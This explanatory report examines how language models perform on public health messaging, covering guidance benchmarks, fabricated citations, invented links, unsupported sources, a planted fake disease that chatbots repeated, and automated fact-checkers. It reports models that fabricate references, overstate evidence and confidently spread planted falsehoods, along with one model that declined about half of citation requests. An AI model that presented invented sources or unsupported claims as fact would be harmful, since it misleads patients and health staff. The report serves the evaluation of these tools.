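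"Error-prone" could mean that the messages contain wrong medical facts or slang that no young Kenyan would use. An agency needs to know which, because a doctor could correct the facts but might not notice the unnatural slang. A sample of 40 messages is also too small to give a precise error rate. If 4 of the 40 contained a medical error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 23%.

### Chatbots and official guidance

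The World Health Organization has its own AI assistant, called S.A.R.A.H., which EMPHNET describes as built specifically for health communication. An international assistant is harder to make accurate than a national one because countries differ in their vaccine schedules and screening ages, so the correct answer may depend on where the user lives.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which issues much of the country's public health guidance, has tested how accurately language models answer questions about that guidance. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) used 687 government documents to create PubHealthBench, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. They tested 24 models without letting them search the web or look up the guidance.

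They also gave the models 760 of the questions without the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers, as a chatbot would. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each answer agreed with the guidance. The table compares the results for some of the models on the same 760 questions.

| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Correct in written answers |
|---|---|---|
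| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% |
| Phi-4 14B | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% |

An agency that picks a chatbot by its multiple-choice score could choose badly. GPT-4.5 had the highest multiple-choice score but did much worse than o1 when it had to write its own answers. A model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others, but members of the public don't list options when they ask a question.

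The researchers also gave 600 of the multiple-choice questions to five people who were not public health specialists, and advised them to spend no more than two minutes on each. They could use a search engine but no AI tools. They got 88% right, which was lower than the best models' scores. But the researchers made no such comparison for written answers, which are what people get from a chatbot.

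The judge rejected written answers that left out key details or added information that wasn't in the guidance supplied to it, even if nothing in them was false. Omissions and contradictions were the main problems. Harris and colleagues read some of o1's contradictions themselves and found that many concerned the timing of an intervention.

One question was how long staff should keep watching closely for new cases when scabies, a contagious skin disease caused by mites, breaks out in a place such as a care home. The guidance calls for 12 weeks from the start of symptoms in the last known case, but o1 recommended four weeks after everyone had finished treatment. A care home that followed o1's advice could stop looking too soon and miss the return of the outbreak.

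In another case, o1 generated advice that people who had already had one type of meningitis vaccine should wait at least 12 months before having a broader one. The guidance allows the second vaccine after any interval. The wording of the answer would not have alerted a reader to the mistake, and the answer cited the relevant chapter of the government's vaccination handbook.

The models did better on guidance written for the general public, which most users of a public chatbot would ask about. On those questions, 86% of o1's written answers were correct, compared with 71% for clinical guidance.

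### Giving the chatbot the guidance

A chatbot run by a health agency would normally have access to the agency's documents. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, tested this arrangement for UKHSA. They divided the guidance into 5,358 passages and used search software to find the most relevant ones for each question. The best setup, which matched passages by both meaning and keyword, ranked the right passage first for 80% of the questions and in the top five for 97%.

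With these passages, the multiple-choice scores rose to about 99% for the best of the 11 models. Small models gained the most, with Llama 3.1 8B improving from 80% to 98% and Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 96%. An agency could run either on its own computers, which would help it control costs.

These scores probably make the models look more reliable than they would be in practice. Harris and colleagues had estimated that even an ideal candidate would score only about 97%, because some of the questions are ambiguous. Models exceeded this figure, probably because they could see the passage each question came from and could recognise the intended answer even where another option was equally good. People who write to a chatbot don't base their questions on a passage of government guidance.

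Feldman and colleagues also had the models write answers to the 760 questions, using up to 15 passages for each. The medium-sized and large models usually included all the key points, but often added more than the question required. Even the best model kept to the passage containing the answer in only 64% of its answers.

The additional material in the other 36% may have come from other official passages, so it was not necessarily false, but it can still mislead. For example, a healthy adult who asks when to have a vaccine may follow the wrong schedule if the answer also includes the one for people with weakened immune systems. The models added more when the search software ranked the right passage lower, so better search could reduce the problem.

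The number of written answers that contained factual errors is harder to determine. Feldman and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, and compared its decisions on 100 answers with those of two human experts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's judgements of factual consistency scored 0.06 with one expert and 0.17 with the other. The experts scored only 0.46 with each other. Feldman and colleagues therefore treat the model's factual consistency scores as indicative only.

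This is also a reason to be cautious about o1's 74% score in the earlier study. In a trial, GPT-4o-mini judged answers with more than 99% accuracy, but the researchers had built those answers from options already known to be right or wrong. Real answers are harder to judge because they can be partly right, or correct but incomplete. The two studies also used different criteria, so the 74% and 64% figures don't show that access to the guidance made written answers worse.

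*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a set of 30 medical benchmarks that included the multiple-choice test PubHealthBench. The average score on PubHealthBench was 83.1%, the highest for any of the benchmarks with automatically checkable answers. The average includes many small models, so it understates what the best ones can do.

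Warner and colleagues also found that reordering the answer options could change a model's multiple-choice test score, even for some of the leading models. An agency would therefore learn little about a public chatbot from a further rise in these scores. It would learn much more from current models' written answers, checked by people who know the guidance.

Such a test should also include questions that the guidance does not answer, because the public will ask about a rumour that started yesterday or a supplement that no official document mentions. The right response may then be to say that there is no official advice and suggest a pharmacist or doctor. Every question in PubHealthBench has an answer somewhere in the documents, so a chatbot could score 99% without ever having to respond this way.

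## What goes wrong when a generated message cites its sources?

A citation should let readers check a claim for themselves. When a language model writes the citation, staff have to check it too, because a false citation can look exactly like a correct one.

Suppose the county health department wants to include evidence in a post about the vaccine it offers from the age of 50. The model writes that one dose halves the risk of a hospital stay, and cites a 2024 trial with a title, four authors, a journal and a link. Readers can rely on this citation only if it passes four tests:

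- The trial exists.
- The details are right, so that readers can find it.
- The trial supports the claim about hospital stays.
- The trial is sound enough to rely on.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a similar division and notes that the usual citation display often shows only whether a source exists, and not always reliably. The other tests take more work, and judging whether a trial is sound may require an expert.

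### Works that do not exist

The department can start by searching for the trial's title. If nobody published such a trial, the reference is fabricated. The model has predicted what a reference on this subject would look like, just as it may predict a plausible dose.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. Eight developers had released the models between March 2023 and May 2026. Each model had to give a title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, a code that leads to one particular paper.

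The researchers searched for every title in four large indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar, and checked close matches by hand. They accepted any real paper, even if it wasn't the one originally cited. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that was in none of the indexes, and only 14.9% were correct in every field.

Newer models did better. The five released in 2026 named a nonexistent work in 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%. But results varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of its references, and within each developer's lineup, the smallest model found the fewest real papers. A department that runs a small model on its own computers is therefore likely to get worse references than these averages.

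The test may have been harder for the models than ordinary writing. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one the researchers had already identified as fabricated, so some of those claims may have no real source. The models rarely repeated the published fakes and usually made up new ones, so a list of known fabricated references would catch very few of the models' fabrications.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of requests, but it also declined 52.1% of them. Out of every 100 requests, it supplied about 48 references, of which about 10 (21.3%) were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and its fabrication rate was 13.0%. The 10.2% tells an editor how many fabricated references to expect in drafts, while the 21.3% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a reference that Opus 4.8 has already supplied.

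How often a model declines to give a reference also depends on what people ask it. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of questions about rosacea, a skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 consistently supplied references, but fabrication rates ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Topaz and colleagues showed the models a passage with a visible gap and asked for a complete reference, which may have made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to supply one.

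None of the 26 models could search the web during the test, so their results apply to a department that asks a model to cite from memory. A model with access to a database of papers might do much better.

### Wrong details

Even if the department's search finds the trial, the model may have described it wrongly. Topaz and colleagues checked the details of 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was correct in only 51.7% of those that could be assessed. Typically, the model gave the right first author and made up the others.

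Results for three of the better models show that a model's ability to find a real paper poorly predicted whether it would describe that paper correctly.

| Model | Responses that named a real paper with a working identifier | Share of those with the right authors | Responses correct in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

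Claude Opus 4.6 scored best of the 26 models at getting every field of a reference right. If its errors were independent, a leaflet with three of its references would still have all three right only about 16% of the time.

In another 12.0% of all responses, the title belonged to a real paper but the identifier did not lead to it. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. If the vaccine post had the same fault, a resident who followed the link would find an unrelated article and might wrongly conclude that the department had made up the trial.

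Once staff have found the paper, they can easily correct wrong details in a citation by copying the paper's record from a database. Topaz and colleagues suggest that software should also insert the whole record, so that the model doesn't have to fill in any details.

### Invented and dead links

A social media post seldom has room for a full reference, so it usually gives a link. Models with web search can copy the address of a page they have just found, but they still seem to make some addresses up. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited, depending on the system, had probably never existed.

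To reach these figures, the researchers tried to open each address. If it was dead, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. If they found one, they counted the address as a real page that had since disappeared; otherwise, they counted it as invented. The archive is incomplete, so they may have counted some real pages as invented.

The highest rate of invented web addresses, 13.3%, came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode, in which the software runs many searches and writes a long report. It cited 113 addresses per question on average, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research system cited 41 addresses per question and invented 3.5% of them. A long list of links therefore doesn't show that the links are reliable.

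Medicine was among the worst fields in a second test, which covered 32 subjects and three models. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 4.0% of its links in mathematics. The medical figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.1% and 5.3%. These figures count both invented addresses and pages that had disappeared, so they don't show that models invent more addresses in medicine, but readers can't check the evidence through either kind of dead link.

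Rao and colleagues then gave each of the three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests addresses and looks for archived copies. The models could replace bad links before finishing their answers. On a set of 435 questions, the share of dead links fell to under 1% for all three:

| Model | Dead links without the checker | Dead links with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
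| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the exact rates are uncertain. The researchers report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses looked invented, which is inconsistent with a total of 0.6% for dead links. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

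In an early trial, a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the link checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still not live.

A live link shows only that a page opens. The link in the vaccine post could lead to the journal's home page, a different trial or a shop that sells supplements, and urlhealth would accept any of these, as well as the link to the orthodontics paper. A model could lower its share of dead links by replacing a relevant page that has moved with an irrelevant one that still opens.

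### Real sources that do not support the claim

Suppose the link in the vaccine post opens the right trial. In that trial, one dose halved the number of people who caught the disease, but too few participants went into hospital for the researchers to compare hospital stays. The post's claim about hospital stays may still be true, but this trial isn't evidence for it, and someone has to read the trial to find that out.

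Researchers at Stanford University built a system called SourceCheckup to check the sources that language models cite in medical answers. The system writes medical questions and collects a model's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into single statements and uses GPT-4 to judge whether any of the sources supports each one. The researchers describe the preprint of their study in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), and they published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

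The researchers compared GPT-4's judgements with those of doctors, who reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources. GPT-4's judgements matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. It is therefore reasonable to use GPT-4 for a large comparison, although it could still be wrong about a particular statement.

In one study, researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four models gave many invalid web addresses. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 with web search, did not have this problem, but up to 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Gemini Pro did worst, with about 10% of its answers fully supported.

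In one answer, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting setting of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source did not address this claim because it covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. Another answer stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the cited source concluded that they do not. A reader who saw only the links could not have known that either citation failed to support its claim.

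The results also depended on where the questions came from. The researchers based them on a reference work for doctors, a Reddit forum where the public asks for medical advice, and pages from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. For the Reddit questions, only 30% of the answers from GPT-4 with search were fully supported. Stanford HAI notes that these questions often have no clear answer and span several areas of medicine. A health agency's chatbot would receive many questions like these.

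These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A statement can also be true even if its citation doesn't support it. For example, the department might correctly write that smoking causes lung cancer but cite a paper on asthma. It should still replace the citation, because a reader who checks it and finds nothing relevant may stop trusting the rest of the post.

Chatbots can give good answers with bad references. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Some questions had one correct answer, and others asked for an open list. Two experts in each subject rated the answers.

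Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, meaning that they could lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. ScienceAlert reports that 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions.

The researchers also asked each chatbot for ten scientific references at a time and scored them for accuracy and completeness. The median score was 40%. In 25 attempts, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that did not exist.

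CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* adds that the chatbots did best on vaccines. But none of their reference lists on vaccines was fully accurate, if the 25 attempts at a list were one for each chatbot in each subject. A model can learn from many sources that a vaccine is effective without being able to name any of them correctly, so the references it supplies may not be where its answer came from.

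A chatbot can also do poorly on answers but well on references. Grok gave highly problematic answers in this audit more often than chance would explain. But *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* scored references from 0 to 5 for hallucination, and Grok averaged 0.2, compared with 1.0 for ChatGPT and 3.0 for Meta AI. The two studies probably used different versions of Grok, and Meta AI's score is based on only ten references. Still, an agency choosing a chatbot should test its answers and references separately.

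The audit by Tiller and colleagues probably overstates how often ordinary users get bad answers, since most people don't try to mislead a chatbot. It also tested old chatbot versions. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The audit did not measure whether each reference supported its answer, so SourceCheckup is better evidence on that point.

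More recent work on cancer treatment shows that a model can misreport a study it has correctly identified. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had a GPT model and a Gemini model draft updates to guidance on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. Manual review found 62 errors in the GPT drafts and 36 in the Gemini drafts. GPT took the wrong data from a study 15 times, invented 12 studies, and repeatedly swapped the first and last authors.

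Both models overstated the evidence, often describing modest effects as "practice-changing". This is harder to notice than a wrong number because the study does report a benefit. For example, a post might say a vaccine "keeps you out of hospital" when the trial it cites found only that hospital stays might have fallen slightly. A checker who looked only for the words "vaccine" and "hospital stays" in the trial would approve the post.

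### Unsound sources

Even if the trial does report that one dose halved hospital stays, the department still needs to know whether to rely on it. The journal may have retracted the paper since the model found it, or someone may have made up the whole trial. The trial may have tested an older version of the vaccine, or its participants may all have been under 40, in which case the result may not apply to the residents who will read the post.

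The invented condition bixonimania shows what can happen with made-up research. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up its symptoms of sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how a loose mention of a condition on the internet could become a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answers.

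She and her team began with a blog post in March 2024, then added another post and two preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. She gave the lead author a job at an invented university because she expected AI developers to rank universities highly as sources.

Anyone who read the preprints could see that they were a joke. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". One paper stated that "this entire paper is made up". The authors thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and credited part of the funding to the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

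Chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania, a disease that scientists had invented. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched those of the disease.

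Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, which made the mistake easier. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested ordinary causes such as allergies and conjunctivitis. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. A patient with an unexplained symptom might well have the same conversation.

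Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use. But Copilot described the disease within weeks of the first blog post, much sooner than developers can usually train and release a model, so it probably found the pages through a live web search. If so, search made the problem worse by giving the chatbot a new source that nobody had reviewed.

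Researchers then cited one of the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, since they could now find it in a reviewed article as well as in blogs and preprints. She did not measure the article's effect. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server has removed both preprints.

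The experiment does not show how often chatbots cite fake research. It involved a single disease with an unfamiliar name, so the chatbots had no genuine articles to contradict the false ones. A fake trial of a well-known vaccine would appear alongside many real ones. The bixonimania result applies better to a new supplement or a rumoured side effect, because the only pages about it may come from the people who started it.

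A message that cited the preprints correctly would have failed only the test of soundness. To catch it, someone had to read the preprints and recognise that they were nonsense, which evidently nobody had done when writing the *Cureus* article.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

Citation errors can also appear in official government reports. In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children, with more than 500 citations. Kennedy described its science as "gold-standard". Within days, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven sources that did not appear to exist.

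The report listed epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents. She does study mental health, but she told NOTUS she had not written the paper. Another reference listed Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung diseases, as first author of a paper on the overprescription of asthma drugs. He also denied writing it. He had done similar research, but in a single Texas insurance programme with data from 2011 to 2015, and he objected to applying its results to the whole country in 2025.

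These references would fool a casual reader because the named researchers work on roughly the right subjects. Searching for the titles showed that the references were fake. The only Google result for the asthma paper's title was the commission's report.

NOTUS also found that the report had described some real studies wrongly. The commission cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but a statistician who worked on the review said it had not included therapy. Mariana Figueiro said the report had cited her study of screens and sleep as research on children, but the participants were college students. The report also named the wrong journal. The citation of her study therefore failed the tests of detail and support.

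*The Washington Post* found a marker associated with OpenAI's citation software in at least 37 footnotes, which is strong evidence that someone used AI to prepare at least some of the references. The marker doesn't establish who used the software or whether it also wrote the report's claims. People can misdescribe studies without AI, so the marker does not explain every error NOTUS found.

The White House blamed formatting problems, which can explain a wrong issue number but not a citation to a paper that nobody wrote. A health department spokesperson said that the department had corrected minor errors and that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". The administration removed the seven nonexistent sources, but NOTUS found new errors in the updated version. If the claims stay the same after their sources are removed, readers can't know what evidence the commission relied on.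 Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told PolitiFact (2025) that readers can't judge such information without disclosure or a process of verification.

### Fabricated references in medical journals

Citing only peer-reviewed papers does not fully avoid these problems, because some of the references in those papers are now fabricated. Topaz's team published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and came from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles.

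CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how researchers identified fabricated references. Software compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. When the two didn't match, further filters removed false alarms, and the researchers searched for the title in four indexes. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

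| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. About 91% of the references the system flagged were fabricated, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be real works. Most of the affected papers had only one or two. In the worst case, a 2025 paper on a type of bladder surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and all 18 carried the names of real urologists.

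Even in early 2026, the audit detected no fabricated references in 276 out of 277 papers. But it probably missed many fabricated references, because the software couldn't check references without an identifier, and references to works that don't exist are more likely than most to lack one.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far more hallucinated references than the *Lancet* audit, using a method that does not depend on identifiers. They counted references whose titles they couldn't match to any known work, then subtracted the number expected from the rate before language models became common. For PubMed Central alone, they estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, about twice as many in one month as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Their estimate for all of 2025, across PubMed Central and three preprint collections,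 was 146,932.

Zhao and colleagues do not identify individual fakes, so they could be overcounting if other kinds of reference error have also become more common since 2022. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum because Topaz's team could list the fakes it found. In both studies, the steepest rise starts in mid-2024.

This timing fits the spread of language models, because papers usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also links the rise to AI writing tools. But the audit did not establish who or what produced each reference. Topaz's team says the rise could also reflect the growth of paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, or changes in which journals the archive includes.

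Careful authors can also miss fabricated references. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he began the audit after a chatbot inserted one into a commentary he was writing. He knew about the problem and had checked his references, but he missed the fabricated one until the journal's editor noticed it.

Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references got past editors and reviewers into the published versions. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that screening software can't always recognise realistic fakes. The journal rejects a manuscript if it finds inappropriate references, even when it has already begun the acceptance process.

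At the time of the audit, journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews matter more to a health agency than most single studies because the committees that write clinical guidelines rely on them.

The county health department could therefore cite a real review in a respected journal that does say the vaccine halves hospital stays. If the review took that figure from a trial that never took place, staff would find out only by checking the review's references.

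## Can software check the facts in a message before it goes out?

A program can check a health message in seconds and may catch errors that nobody has time to look for. But in published tests, these programs miss many false claims and flag many true ones. They work best when they can compare a message with current official guidance and the message stays close to that guidance.

### One post, step by step

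Most checkers build on two methods for scoring text written by language models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits biographies into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) looks for evidence with Google Search instead.

A typical checker splits a message into claims and restates each one so that it makes sense on its own. It then searches for evidence and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. Finally, the software or a staff member revises the message or blocks it.

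Suppose the county health department offers a shingles vaccine from the age of 50, and its software drafts this post:

> The shingles vaccine is free for everyone aged 65 and over. You need two doses, two to six months apart. If you have a fever, wait until you've recovered. It can't give you shingles.

If every step works, the checker might produce this result:

| Restated claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
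|---|---|---|
| The department offers the free shingles vaccine from the age of 65 | Current guidance gives 50 | Contradicted |
| The shingles vaccine takes two doses, two to six months apart | Current guidance agrees | Supported |
| People with a fever should recover before having the shingles vaccine | Current guidance agrees | Supported |
| The shingles vaccine can't cause shingles | No relevant passage | Undecided |

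The department would then correct the age and either find a source for the last claim or delete it. But each of these steps can introduce an error.

A program that splits the post too finely might turn the third sentence into "You have a fever" and "You should wait". Nobody can check the first against guidance, and the second is bad advice for most readers. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found many such fragments when they used FActScore's instructions to split medical answers. Only 14 of the 75 claims this produced from three answers were usable. One sentence about what a doctor might do if certain tests were rare became the claim that the tests were rare.

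Instructions written for medical text did better, with 28 usable claims out of 39. A third method, VeriScore, produced only 10 claims from the same answers, 9 of them usable. It found nothing to check in about 15% of the full set of 300 answers, although all of them contained medical advice. If the program drops a claim at this step, no later step can catch an error in it.

Small models may miss many claims. In *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, researchers translated the transcripts of 286 mental health videos into Bangla and compared the models' output with an expert's annotations. The best model, Phi-4, found about 53% of what the expert had marked, and about 81% of what it produced was correct. It found just 31% in the original English, so the language was not the only problem. The researchers say these scores cover both claim extraction and misinformation detection,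 so it is unclear how many of the misses came from extraction.

Keeping related clauses together can help software find false statements. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested "snippets", which might combine a lab result with its normal range or a piece of advice with its condition. People divided 276 answers to medical questions into 2,524 snippets. All six models were better at finding false snippets than false single claims. When software rather than people grouped the claims, only the strongest model, GPT-5.4, did significantly better than with single claims, and four of the others did worse.

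The program can also restate a claim wrongly. In the sample post, "it" in the last sentence means the vaccine, but a program might read it as the fever and check whether a fever can cause shingles. The error in the age limit is harder to catch. If the program restates the first sentence as "People aged 65 and over can have the vaccine free", the claim is true, because everyone over 65 is also over 50. The checker would pass it, but a 55-year-old would conclude that the offer doesn't apply to them. The program has to restate what a reader would understand, which is that the offer starts at 65.

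The checker might retrieve last year's leaflet, which still gives 65, and find support for the wrong age. It might also search PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, which contains trials of shingles vaccines but not the age at which one county offers them.

The model may misjudge a claim even when it has the right evidence. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Chinese medical texts, half of which contained a single error. One text listed "intermittent cardiac arrest" among the symptoms of varicose veins. Models often detected that a text was wrong but marked a correct part as the error. If that happened with the sample post, staff might change the number of doses and leave the age at 65.

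Revision can add errors too. A model told to correct the age may also change "two to six months" in the next sentence to "two or six months", so the checker has to examine the revised post as well. The tests described here score verdicts, not revisions, so they don't show how often revision adds errors.

### Factual precision

Min and colleagues summarise the verdicts in a score called factual precision:

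factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The sample post has two supported claims out of four, so it scores 50%. Min and colleagues used the average score to compare models. In 2023, human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies an average of 58% and those from Perplexity, which could search the web, 71%. The researchers also built an automatic version that estimated a model's average to within about two percentage points of the human result. But an average can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. An agency deciding whether to release a particular post needs the individual verdicts to be right.

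The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but health advice often doesn't. A post with nine correct claims and a dangerous dose would score 90%, the same as if its one error were a misspelt street name. A health agency would do better to block any post containing a claim that the source contradicts than to set a minimum score.

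Factual precision also ignores omissions. Once the department has corrected the age and found a source for the last claim, the post scores 100%, and it would still score 100% if the software then deleted the advice about fever. *FactAlign* (2024) adopted a scoring method from SAFE that also rewards a model for the number of supported facts it provides, up to a target of 100. This discourages very short answers, but counting facts can't detect whether a post has left out a warning its readers need.

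### Scores on health claims

Many studies report a score out of 100 called F1, which is high only if a checker finds most of the false claims and most of its flags are correct. Some studies calculate F1 for each verdict and take the average.

*Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes CER, a system for checking health claims. CER searches PubMed abstracts for evidence, and a language model writes an explanation of what the evidence implies for the claim. A smaller model, trained on claims with known verdicts, reads the claim, the evidence and the explanation, and gives the final verdict. The researchers added this last step because the language model's reasoning might contain gaps or contradict its conclusion.

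CER's best F1 scores were 69.9 on HealthFC (750 health questions that people search for online), 62.2 on SciFact (about 1,400 scientific claims) and 95.2 on BioASQ-7b (745 biomedical claims). About 82% of the BioASQ-7b claims are true, and CER's score on them is only 4.9 points above the 90.3 that Barone and colleagues report for a program that calls every claim true.

Barone and colleagues also report that CER's score on HealthFC falls to 40.6 without the scientific evidence. However, they give the same score for the language model answering alone, so some of the drop probably comes from losing the trained classifier.

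The best 2026 results come from BioCheck Agent, which Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) describe in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*. It runs up to five PubMed searches for a claim, reads up to five abstracts from each, and writes a report that quotes evidence for and against the claim. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do this by rewarding correct verdicts and relevant evidence, and penalising quotations or PubMed numbers that didn't match what it had retrieved.

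BioCheck Agent gave the right verdict on 90.1% of SciFact claims and 77.4% of HealthFC claims. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, used the same search tool without the special training and got 81.2% and 72.5% right. A small model trained for the task may therefore check claims better than a large general one, and an agency can run it on its own computers.

The HealthFC result is more relevant to a health department, because the claims come from the public's questions and the model had not been trained on them. But Wang and colleagues tested only claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, leaving out the 423 of 750 for which HealthFC's experts had found the evidence insufficient. A checker in real use would have to handle such claims too, and the right response to many health claims is that the evidence doesn't yet settle them.

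Familiar rumours are easier to check. *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 2,708 claims from a Chinese fact-checking site, such as that children cannot develop diabetes. ChatGPT-4 judged 87.3% correctly without looking anything up. The site had already published its verdicts, so some may have been in the models' training data. The models made the most mistakes on food and nutrition, which are common subjects for health posts.

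Some models flag far too much, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". Half of their medical texts were wrong, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.6. When several copies of a model debated each text, they found more of the real errors but also raised more false alarms. Medical professionals scored only 75.2. The researchers had removed texts that all seven of their screening models classified correctly, so models would probably do better on ordinary text.

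### Checking whole videos

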